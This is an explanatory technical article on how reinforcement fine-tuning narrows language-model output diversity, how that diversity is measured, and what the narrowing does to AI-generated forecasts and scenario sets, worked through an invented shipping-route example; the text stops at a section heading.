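# Loss of output diversity from reinforcement fine-tuning, and its effect on AI-generated forecasts and scenarios

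## What is output diversity, and why does a forecast need it?

Output diversity is how much a language model's answers differ in content when the model receives the same prompt many times. A language model is a program that continues text, and most prompts allow more than one continuation, so two runs of the same prompt can produce different stories or different guesses about who will win an election. Developers train language models in several stages, and the finished model usually gives more similar answers than the model they started with. Researchers use the term mode collapse when a model's answers concentrate on one or a few possibilities although others are also valid.

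Varied wording is different from varied content. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) compares earlier studies and finds that they use "diversity" to mean anything from varied vocabulary to the range of concepts in the answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had models write stories before and after training. The trained model used a more varied vocabulary, but its stories were much more similar in meaning. For a forecast, only varied content matters, because five differently worded predictions of the same ceasefire amount to one prediction.

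Language models now forecast about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. The institute last collected the superforecasters' own predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from those. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead too small to distinguish from chance. Success in such contests is much stronger evidence about the probabilities that AI systems submit than about whether a model, asked how a situation might develop, will come up with more than the obvious answer.

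### A distribution over answers

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one, and the model repeats the process with that token added to the text. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the probability of a whole answer as the probability of its first token given the prompt, times the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first, and so on to the last token. A prompt therefore determines a probability for every possible answer, and each run draws one answer from that distribution.

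Many different responses can state the same outcome. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, add up the probabilities of all the responses that state each outcome, and these totals form the model's distribution over outcomes. Researchers usually can't compute the totals exactly, so they run the prompt many times and estimate each one by the outcome's sampled frequency, which is the share of responses that state it.

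The sampling procedure also affects diversity. *Heads or Tails* (2025) gives the example of a model that simulates a coin and leans very slightly towards heads. If the procedure always takes the most likely token, the output is heads every time. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities for each next token. Repetitive answers can therefore come from the model's probabilities, the sampling procedure, or both.

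In an invented example, a conflict closes a shipping route, and the closure can end in five ways. The true probability of each ending is assumed, and so is how often a narrowed model names it over many runs.

| How the closure ends | Assumed true probability | Sampled frequency, narrowed model |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides negotiate a reopening | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Warships escort traffic through | 0.25 | 0.16 |
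| One side gives up the blockade | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| An outside power takes over the route | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Shipping companies abandon the route for good | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The narrowed model ranks the endings in the correct order of likelihood but gets the proportions wrong. The last two endings together have a true probability of 0.15, but the model names them in only 3% of its answers.

### The stages of training

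Developers begin with a base model, which they train only to predict the next token of existing text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process for a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are all public. The first phase used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and smaller batches of selected material followed. A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Given a question about the shipping route, it may answer, or it may add three similar questions.

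Post-training is all the training done after the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model on them, still by next-token prediction, to write similar responses.

Preference optimisation uses comparisons between responses to train a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses, and developers fit a reward model to predict those picks. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The training objective also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the language model from moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips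 the reward model and trains directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

In mathematics and programming, a simple rule can replace the human judge. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a verifier that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as deterministic and rule-based. It checks whether the final answer matches the known solution, or whether the code passes its tests. The model samples several answers, the verifier scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. RLVR and RLHF are both reinforcement fine-tuning because the scores apply to answers sampled from the model during training. Standard DPO is a post-training method but not reinforcement fine-tuning, because it learns from a fixed collection of pairs.

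Researchers have had evidence for some years that these steps reduce variety. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on summarising and following instructions. Models trained with RLHF performed better on inputs unlike the training data, but their outputs were significantly less diverse.

### A probability, a frequency and a set of scenarios

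Whether lost variety harms a forecast depends on what the user wants from the model. Someone who asks how likely a negotiated reopening is will get a stated probability, which is a number written in the model's answer. Someone who asks about all five endings may get "0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05". If a model writes exactly this on each of a hundred runs, its output diversity is zero, but its forecast is still well spread because every answer gives probabilities for all five endings.

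Variation in a stated probability from one run to the next is mostly a nuisance. A forecast that moves from 0.40 to 0.60 on a second run, with no new information, is hard to act on. Some systems are fairly steady. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports five repeat runs of a forecasting system on 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The standard deviation of the final probability was below 0.10 for 94–96% of the questions, although a deviation just under 0.10 still allows a forecast to vary between 0.30 and 0.50. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) made three identical calls for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96% of the variance lay between the survey responses and very little between the calls. Numerical forecasts were less stable in *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026), which took the median of five runs because single runs differed substantially.

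To estimate probabilities by sampling, the user asks "How will the closure end?" a hundred times and counts how often each ending comes up. The spread therefore has to appear across the answers, in the right proportions, rather than within a single answer. If the model names the negotiated reopening every time, that ending gets a frequency of 1.00 and the rest get zero, regardless of the probabilities the model would have written if asked for them.

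In practice, this gap between stating a distribution and sampling from it is large. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told OpenAI's gpt-4o to choose among five options with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. It gave the same option in all 200 separate calls. With two options at 0.70 and 0.30, it again gave only one of them, although it stated both probabilities correctly when asked to describe the distribution. Arabi and colleagues told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, and it put a probability of 0.678 on heads.

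The description task is arguably trivial here, because the prompt already contains the numbers. Jang and colleagues partly addressed this objection with a further test on 100 questions from American opinion surveys, where the model has to supply the distribution from what it learned in training. In one condition they ran the model once for each of 100 simulated respondents and pooled the answers. In the other they asked once for the distribution of answers in the whole population. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match with the real survey) to 1 (no overlap), the pooled answers scored 0.46 and the single description scored 0.22. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which compares models with human behaviour on nine tasks, most general-purpose models also came closer to the human distribution by describing it than by repeated sampling. These tests show that the spread a model states can differ from the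 spread of its sampled answers, but none of them concerns future events, so they don't show how large the difference is in forecasting.

Someone who asks for a set of scenarios wants coverage, meaning that every plausible outcome appears somewhere in the set. A planner with room for five scenarios about the shipping route would want each of the five endings once, including the 5% ending. Five draws from a model that matched the true probabilities perfectly would contain only about three different endings on average, because the likelier ones would repeat. The scenarios therefore have to be made different deliberately, and *Polyscene* (2026) treats scenario planning as a kind of diversity planning, the search for several plans that differ from one another. The resulting set should not be read as a forecast, because each ending makes up a fifth of it, while the true probabilities range from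 0.05 to 0.40.

### How to tell a good probability from a bad one

Calibration is agreement between probabilities and results. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Calibration can be judged only across many forecasts, because a single closure ends only once, and one ending can't show whether 0.40 was the right probability for it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv because researchers can replay a game as often as they like and see the whole distribution of outcomes. Real shipping routes can't be replayed, so the true probabilities in the table have to be assumed.

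If 40% of closures end in negotiation, a forecaster who answers 0.40 for every closure is calibrated but gives no information about any particular case. *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes the usual requirement besides calibration, which is sharpness, or how concentrated the forecast is. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard aim for AI forecasters in the same terms, as forecasts that are as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated. The calibration requirement is important here because a narrowed model is very sharp, but its 0.68, read as the probability of a negotiated ending, is too high when only 40% of such closures end that way.

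A proper scoring rule combines both requirements in one number. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines it as a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports its true belief. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21. Reporting 0.9 to look decisive raises it to 0.25, because the added penalty in the 30% of cases where the event does not happen outweighs the reduction in the other 70%. Lowering the reported probability to 0.5 also gives an expected penalty of 0.25.

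Pretraining uses a proper scoring rule to train base models. It maximises the log-probability of real text, which Waghmare and Ziegel point out is the same as minimising the logarithmic score. A model scores best by matching the proportions found in the text, including those of rare continuations. Rewarding each correct answer doesn't guarantee this match, and much of the loss of diversity starts from that difference.

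### The right amount of variety

A forecast can also be too diverse. A model that named each ending of the closure with frequency 0.20 would be more varied than the truth, and would name the abandoned route four times as often as it should. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found both too little and too much diversity. They compared how often two independent responses to the same prompt match, for models and for people. On opinion surveys, three of the four models tested repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as human respondents, by the median. On programming problems, they measured how similar two solutions were, and the ratio of model to human similarity ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than human programmers did.

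Some of the variety in a base model's output consists of mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of wrong answers separately from the loss of variety among correct ones. Both occurred, in proportions that depended on the task. Someone forecasting the end of a closure would not want the wrong answers back, but it is hard to restore only the useful variety. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied 14 models and found that they do not reliably rank valid next tokens above invalid ones. A sampling rule loose enough to include the rarer valid continuations also includes some that make no sense, and the errors compound as the answer gets longer.

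## How is diversity measured?

Measuring diversity requires deciding when two answers count as the same, and then combining many such comparisons into one number. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) separate these two steps in methods that treat disagreement between sampled answers as a sign of uncertainty. They argue that researchers have worked mostly on the second step, although the first limits accuracy more. In the shipping example, every answer names one of five endings, so the first step is easy and the example shows the effect of the second step alone.

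### From frequencies to an effective number

Shannon entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p it is −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one outcome has all the probability and ln n when n outcomes are equally likely. The true distribution of endings has an entropy of 1.42, and the narrowed model's distribution has 0.94. These figures are hard to interpret on their own, so ecologists take the exponential, as Friedman and Dieng (2022) explain in *The Vendi Score*. This gives the effective number of species, which is the number of equally common species that would have the same entropy. Applied to endings, it gives 4.1 effective endings before narrowing and 2.6 after.

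Collision probability is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, which equals the sum of the squared probabilities of each outcome. For the true distribution that is 0.40² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.275, and for the narrowed model it is about 0.51. The inverse is again an effective number of outcomes, about 3.6 before narrowing and 2.0 after. Researchers can estimate collision probability directly from repeated runs, as the share of pairs of answers that match.

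Squaring makes small probabilities almost disappear. The last column of this table shows what happens if the narrowed model stops producing the two rarest endings and their probability is divided among the other three in proportion to what each already had.

| Measure | True distribution | Narrowed model | Narrowed model, two rarest endings gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings that can occur | 5 | 5 | 3 |
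| Effective endings, from entropy | 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Effective endings, from collision probability | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

A planner would lose two of the five endings, but the collision-based number would barely change. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes a family of effective numbers, each with an "order". Low orders are sensitive to rare items and high orders to duplicates. The paper recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. Entropy has order 1 and collision probability has order 2.

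The number of distinct endings (order 0) is the measure most sensitive to rare outcomes, but also the hardest to estimate. An ending with a 1% probability is missing from 82% of twenty-run samples, so a small sample can't show whether the model has lost that ending or just rarely produces it.

### How much diversity is right?

An effective number of 2.0 is too low for the shipping route only because the true number is 3.6. Skobelev and colleagues make this comparison with the collision ratio, the model's collision probability divided by that of a target distribution. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 indicates too much variety. The narrowed model has a ratio of 1.84, so its effective number of endings is a little more than half what it should be.

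Many studies compare a trained model only with its base model. This shows whether training raised or lowered diversity, but not how much diversity the model should have, which depends on the target. Suppose the base model named each of five endings 20% of the time, giving it five effective endings. If training then made the model match the true distribution exactly, the number of effective endings would fall to 3.6, and the comparison would record this improvement as lost diversity.

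A ratio of 1 does not guarantee a good forecast either. A model that named the abandoned route 40% of the time and the negotiated reopening 5% of the time, with the other three endings unchanged, would have exactly the right collision probability but be badly wrong. An accurate model must, however, have roughly the right diversity. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the model's collision probability and the target's is at most the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

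Skobelev and colleagues could take their targets from human answers, but nobody has the target for a single shipping-route closure. A forecaster has to approximate it, for instance from how similar closures ended.

### Comparing texts

Real forecasts are paragraphs, which hardly ever match word for word. The simplest automatic measures divide the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) in a set of answers by the total number of n-grams. Longer answers repeat more n-grams by chance, so Karouzos and colleagues use a corrected version that divides instead by the number of different n-grams that random draws from the vocabulary would produce.

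Neither version measures meaning. "Both sides negotiate a reopening" and "Talks end the blockade" describe the same ending but have no words in common. "One side gives up the blockade" and "Neither side gives up the blockade" contradict each other but share five of their six words.

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a trained encoder computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual diversity score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between all pairs of answers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Paraphrases count as similar, but so do contradictory answers on the same subject. When Hoche and colleagues compared correct answers with versions that changed only the key fact, the average similarity over 1,000 such pairs was 0.91. On this measure, a forecast that a route will reopen by March and a forecast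 that it won't would probably look like near-duplicates.

The average distance between pairs also changes little as an already varied set becomes more varied. If the answers fall into two equally common and completely dissimilar groups, the average distance in a large sample is 0.5. With four groups it is 0.75, and with eight it is 0.875. Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi score, which doubles whenever the number of groups doubles, partly to avoid this problem.

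To compute the Vendi score of n answers, one fills an n-by-n table with the similarity of every pair, divides each entry by n and finds the table's eigenvalues. These show how much of the sample lies along each independent direction of variation. The eigenvalues sum to 1, so one can calculate their entropy as if they were probabilities. The score is the exponential of that entropy. It ranges from 1, when all the answers are the same, to n, when they are all completely different. If two answers have a similarity of 1 when their endings match and 0 otherwise, the Vendi score equals the entropy-based effective number, 4.1 and 2.6 in the shipping example.

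The Vendi score can also reflect how outcomes are combined with causes. In an invented example, two sets each contain four forecasts, and each forecast names a cause (sanctions or an attack on a tanker) and an outcome (negotiation or naval escorts). In the first set, two forecasts have sanctions leading to negotiation and two have an attack leading to escorts. The second set contains each of the four possible combinations once. Two forecasts have a similarity of 1 if both cause and outcome match, 0.5 if one matches and 0 if neither does. The average distance (1 minus similarity) between pairs of forecasts is 0.67 in both sets, but the Vendi score is 2.0 for the first set and 2.8 for the second.

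The Vendi score depends on the similarity function used to compute it. Karouzos and colleagues compute their Vendi scores from the same embeddings as their average distances, so they warn that agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The score also doesn't measure quality, so Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a measure that does.

Another approach uses a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues turn these estimates into a score that is near 0 when the answers imply one another, near 1 when they are unrelated, and above 1 when they mostly contradict one another. This method catches the reversed fact that an embedding can miss, but it can also rate answers with the same meaning as different. When Hoche and colleagues gave such classifiers pairs of correct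 answers of very different lengths, like "It is Paris" and a longer sentence with the same content, the average similarity was only 0.29.

The classifiers are also trained on single sentences, so researchers must split longer answers. Karouzos and colleagues match sentences by position, for example the third sentence of one answer with the third of another, which is a crude way to compare two scenarios. They add that a high contradiction score on contested topics could reflect either several real points of view or incoherence.

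### Why wording can diversify while meaning narrows

The measures can move in opposite directions on the same answers. In Karouzos and colleagues' story-writing test, the corrected n-gram score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the trained reasoning model, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The n-gram score pools the words of all the answers, so one story with varied wording raises it even if all the other stories share a plot. A base model that repeats phrases within each story gets a low score even if the stories differ from one another.

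*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) tested this problem directly. Crowd workers wrote sets of responses to a prompt, varying the wording in every set but the content only in some. A good measure of content diversity has to tell the two kinds of set apart. Later papers cite the results in conflicting ways. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* cites them as evidence that its n-gram, embedding and NLI measures agree well with human judgement, while *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) cites them as evidence that existing measures often correlate poorly with human judgements of content.

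*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the 2020 paper more specifically. It reports that the 2020 paper examined variation caused by temperature and variation in what people wrote, and that embedding-type measures did worse than human judges on the human-written content. Forecasting depends on content, so the 2020 paper's result on human-written content is the relevant one.

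More recent evidence suggests that the choice of measure matters less for some purposes. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared n-gram measures, embeddings and a language-model judge, and found that all three supported the same conclusions about which of five generation methods gave more diverse output. The measures agreed less about individual outputs, such as which of ten responses to a prompt was the most novel. The n-gram measures were also close to their maximum once the judge's score reached 2 or 3 out of 5. Measures that need little computation may therefore be good enough to rank prompting methods on average, but they are a poor way to find the one unusual scenario in a batch. The story-writing result suggests that n-grams are also unreliable for comparing a base model with a trained one.

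### Token entropy

Papers on reinforcement learning often report token entropy, the entropy of the model's next-token distribution averaged over the positions in an answer. It takes little compute to measure during training because it does not require comparing texts. But it can understate or overstate how much the content varies. If every choice in a 200-token answer is certain except one, where the model picks "negotiated" or "military" with equal probability, average token entropy is close to zero, yet the model can give two different forecasts. If the model instead chooses freely between synonyms at all 200 positions, token entropy is high, but every answer makes the same forecast.

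*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked a 7-billion-parameter model that works with both images and text during training. Token entropy collapsed because most low-level tokens became predictable, but semantic entropy, which here measures variety in meaning, stayed high. Semantic entropy also predicted accuracy on held-out problems better than token entropy did.

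The relation between token entropy and semantic diversity also changes with training. According to *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), fine-tuning nearly triples how much semantic diversity rises for a given rise in token entropy. A base model and a fine-tuned model with the same token entropy can therefore differ greatly in how diverse their answers are.

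Image generators show even more clearly that entropy can miss a loss of diversity. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that build a picture in steps and add random noise of a preset strength at each step. That strength alone determines the entropy of each step, so the entropy stayed constant during reinforcement learning while the pictures became more and more alike. Language models have no such fixed noise, so their token entropy does provide some information about diversity.

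### The chance of at least one success

In mathematics and programming, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the reported score is the average over all problems. As *LUMOS* (2026) points out, pass@k doesn't account for variety among correct solutions. A model that writes the same correct solution every time gets a perfect score.

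For rare outcomes, pass@k depends heavily on k. Suppose shipping companies do abandon the route. Ten draws from the true distribution would include that ending 40% of the time, compared with 10% for the narrowed model. With 500 draws, both chances exceed 99%, so the two are almost indistinguishable by pass@k. A large k can also make it hard to tell what a model can do. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a model on a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers. Before any further training, it reached a pass@k of 1 after 8,192 attempts, which guessing could explain.

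Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. A model that solves every problem half the time has the same average success rate on a single attempt as a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. With τ at 0.8, the first model scores 0 and the second scores 0.5.

Forecasters have another reason to be careful with pass@k. A programmer can run the tests and keep the answer that passes, but a forecaster can't know which of 500 endings is right until the closure is over. A high pass@k shows that the model can produce the outcome that later occurred, but not that anyone reading the answers would have taken it seriously.

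### Within one prompt and across prompts

All the measures so far apply to repeated answers to one prompt. The RLHF study also measured diversity across prompts. It drew 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts and averaged the diversity of each set. It then pooled the first output for each prompt and computed the diversity of that pool. This across-prompt measure shows whether a model writes similar text regardless of the question. RLHF reduced it by much less than it reduced diversity within each prompt.

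A forecaster can use measures of diversity both within a prompt and across prompts. A model that gives one fixed ending to each of 500 different conflicts has no diversity within a prompt, but it can have plenty across prompts. If nearly all those endings are negotiated settlements, the low diversity across prompts shows that the model tends to predict settlements. Repeated runs on a single conflict could not reveal this tendency, because a settlement might be a justified forecast for that conflict.

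The same study found no meaningful differences in diversity on instruction following. It suggests that the measures may be the reason, because they were designed for short outputs and RLHF models tend to write longer ones. The RLHF study's scores are also not directly comparable with those of Karouzos and colleagues, because it sampled at temperature 1 and they sampled at 0.6.

### Diversity after removing wrong answers

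Karouzos and colleagues separate the loss of wrong answers from narrowing among correct ones by computing the average embedding distance between all 16 answers to a prompt, then between only the correct answers, which requires at least two. If the distance between correct answers has also fallen after training, the model has narrowed among valid solutions, and the rest of the fall comes from removing errors. The share of the fall that remained among correct answers ranged from less than 10% on one programming test to 83% on a test of following instructions. One weakness is that a poor model gets at least two correct answers mainly on easier prompts, so the figures for two models may come from different sets of problems.

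Shypula and colleagues count answers that are valid and different. They sampled 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended programming tasks. They considered a program valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and counted two valid programs as the same if all their results matched.

Which model looks more diverse can depend on whether diversity is measured over all samples or only the valid ones. Suppose a base model writes 8 valid programs in 32 attempts, all different, and a trained model writes 30, of which 15 are distinct. The trained model produces nearly twice as many distinct valid programs, but half of its valid programs are repeats, while the base model has none. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in preference-tuned models, which had more effective diversity per 32 samples than supervised fine-tuned ones but more duplicates among the valid programs.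 The researchers measured duplication by the share of pairs that differ, because a larger set contains more repeats even when the underlying distribution is the same.

A diversity measure for forecasts should exclude answers that were incoherent or conflicted with facts known when the forecast was made, but keep unlikely outcomes. Keeping only the answers that turned out to be correct would leave one outcome per question, so the measured diversity of outcomes would always be zero. It would also wrongly treat an outcome with a 10% chance as a mistake just because it didn't happen.

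### What a forecaster should count

A forecaster needs to know how many distinct outcomes a model gives and how often it gives each one, counting paraphrases as the same outcome. It helps to write the list of outcomes before reading any answers and to use the same list for every model, because splitting "negotiation" into three kinds raises every count of distinct outcomes.

Automatic grouping of answers by meaning works moderately well. One method groups two answers if an NLI classifier or a language model classifies each as implying the other. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), this method matched human groupings on roughly 80–90% of pairs. Long answers are harder to group, because a small extra detail in one answer means the other no longer implies it. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) therefore replaces the strict test with a looser judgement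 of similarity. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that takes the question together with the answer, which improved the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 test settings. None of these tests involved forecasts.

Zhang and colleagues use a more practical rule: two answers differ only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Their classifier for this rule agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 test pairs, so a forecaster using such a tool should check a sample by hand. Under this rule, two scenarios with the same ending can count as different if their causes differ. For example, a reopening could be forced by insurance costs or arranged by a mediator, and a planner would watch for different warning signs in each case.

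The entropy-based number can also be calculated for combinations of cause and ending. The narrowed model has 2.6 effective endings. If it always gives the same cause for a given ending, it also has 2.6 effective combinations. With two equally common causes for each ending, it would have just over 5, and a planner would have twice as many developments to prepare for, even though the model named each ending as often as before.

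## Why does reinforcement learning narrow a model's outputs?

Reinforcement fine-tuning raises the probability of high-scoring answers, and it does so faster for common answers than for rare ones. The gap in probability between a common answer and a rare one therefore widens even when both are good and earn the same reward. KL penalty settings, small preferences in the reward and sampling noise can all add to the narrowing.

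### How the policy gradient favours common answers

A model that chooses among a few outcomes gives each one a logit, a score that can be any number. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Policy gradient training changes each logit in proportion to how much a small rise in that logit would raise the average reward.

Suppose an outcome has probability p and reward r, and the model's average reward is R. Raising the outcome's logit by a small amount d raises its probability by d × p(1 − p) and lowers each other outcome's probability by d × p times that outcome's own probability. Together, these shifts change the average reward by d × p(r − R). Each logit therefore changes in proportion to its outcome's probability times its advantage, r − R.

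In an invented example, a grader gives answers A and B a reward of 1 and answer C a reward of 0. The average reward at the start is 0.6.

| Answer | Reward | Probability at the start | First push on the logit | Probability once C has fallen to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.40 | +0.16 | 0.88 |
| B | 1 | 0.20 | +0.08 | 0.11 |
| C | 0 | 0.40 | −0.24 | 0.01 |

Outputs A and B have the same advantage, but A starts out twice as likely as B, so its update is twice as large. A ends up eight times as likely as B, although the grader never scored it higher. This calculation involves no sampling noise.

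The gap keeps widening if training continues. The pushes shrink as the average reward approaches 1, but they never reach zero while C has any probability left. The exponential of minus the logit falls at the same speed for A and B, so the difference between the two exponentials stays constant. B's logit therefore has a ceiling, while A's can rise without limit. When C's probability has fallen to 0.1%, A is about 23 times as common as B.

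In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) prove that, in general, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference between their pushes. They conclude that a policy trained only to maximise average reward must eventually collapse onto a few outcomes. A developer who stopped training at 99% accuracy in the example, before the collapse was complete, would still get B in one answer out of nine. Sinha and colleagues also argue that KL penalties oppose the collapse without removing its cause. But a KL penalty changes the objective, so their theorem doesn't determine where training with a penalty ends up.

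The same rule makes bad answers more equal in probability, because if two are equally far below the average reward, the more common one loses probability faster. A common answer can also gain probability faster than a better, rarer one for a while. If half of a model's answers earn a reward of 0.9, 5% earn 1.0 and the rest earn nothing, the average is 0.5, and the push is 0.20 on the common answer and 0.025 on the best one.

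### Sampling and comparison within a group

In practice, training can't compute the effect of every possible answer, so it samples a few. In the simplest method, REINFORCE, a sampled answer that earns a reward gets a higher logit, and every unsampled answer gets a slightly lower one. These updates average out to the exact gradient, but a rare answer's logit rises only in occasional large steps, when that answer is sampled. An answer with a 1% probability is missing from 92% of groups of eight samples, and it may hardly appear in a short training run.

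Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and the usual version then divides this difference by the group's standard deviation. Suppose A and B are both correct answers, with a reward of 1, and C is a wrong answer, with a reward of 0. If a group of eight contains five copies of A, one of B and two of C, the average reward is 0.75 and each correct copy gets an advantage of 0.58. Training therefore reinforces A five times and B once.

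If all eight answers are correct, every advantage is zero and GRPO makes no update from that group, whether it contains four copies of A and four of B or eight copies of A. Each answer's reward doesn't depend on the variety of the group, so nothing in the calculation makes B more likely when it has become rare.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, analysed this behaviour in a bandit, a problem in which the policy chooses one option, called an arm, from a list. Several arms give a reward of 1 and one gives nothing. They proved that REINFORCE without a KL penalty, given small enough steps, ends up choosing a single good arm with probability approaching 1. This happens even if the good arms start out equally likely, because random sampling makes one slightly more likely and the policy gradient then increases the difference.

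Dang and colleagues state the same result for GRPO, but their proof is less secure there. Its estimate of how much the arms' probabilities drift at random applies only to groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and such groups become rare as the model stops choosing the bad arm. The calculation with A, B and C suggests that the conclusion still holds and that the collapse slows as accuracy rises.

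They also proved that REINFORCE with a KL penalty, if it settles on a policy, keeps the good arms in their starting proportions. If A starts out twice as common as B, it stays twice as common. The penalty prevents the collapse but doesn't restore diversity that an earlier training stage removed. If supervised fine-tuning has already made A twenty times as common as B, and the fine-tuned model is both the starting point and the reference for the KL penalty, A stays twenty times as common.

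### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, training maximises the average reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy gives an answer probability p and the reference model gives it q, the KL divergence is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all answers.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective, so r − β ln(p/q) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging shows that p is proportional to q × exp(r/β), and dividing by the sum of this quantity over all answers makes the probabilities sum to 1.

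Suppose the reference model in the shipping example matches the true probabilities, and graders slightly prefer the more expected endings, giving the five endings rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. With β at 0.1, a reward that is 0.1 lower multiplies an ending's probability by 0.37, and a reward that is 0.2 lower multiplies it by 0.14. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these factors gives 0.400, 0.092, 0.074, 0.014 and 0.007. Dividing each by their sum, 0.586, gives how often the narrowed model samples each ending.

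| How the closure ends | Reference | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides negotiate a reopening | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.99995 |
| Warships escort traffic through | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.00003 |
| One side gives up the blockade | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.00002 |
| An outside power takes over the route | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 5 in 10 billion |
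| Shipping companies abandon the route for good | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 3 in 10 billion |

The graders' preferences are the same in every column. A strong penalty keeps the model close to the reference, while a weak one lets a mild preference for negotiation make that outcome nearly certain in the model's outputs.

As β falls towards zero, the best policy's probability concentrates on the answer with the highest reward. If several answers tie, they share all the probability in the same proportions as in the reference model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this second limit the filtered model, since sampling from the reference model and discarding the wrong answers would give the same distribution. If a verifier accepted the first three endings and rejected the last two, the accepted endings' probabilities would approach 0.47, 0.29 and 0.24.

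If β is exactly zero, however, every policy that gives only accepted answers has the same average reward, whether it names one of the three endings or all of them, so the objective doesn't favour any of these policies over the others. Dymetman points out that a penalty of any size breaks this tie in favour of the filtered model.

### A narrow target that excludes no answer

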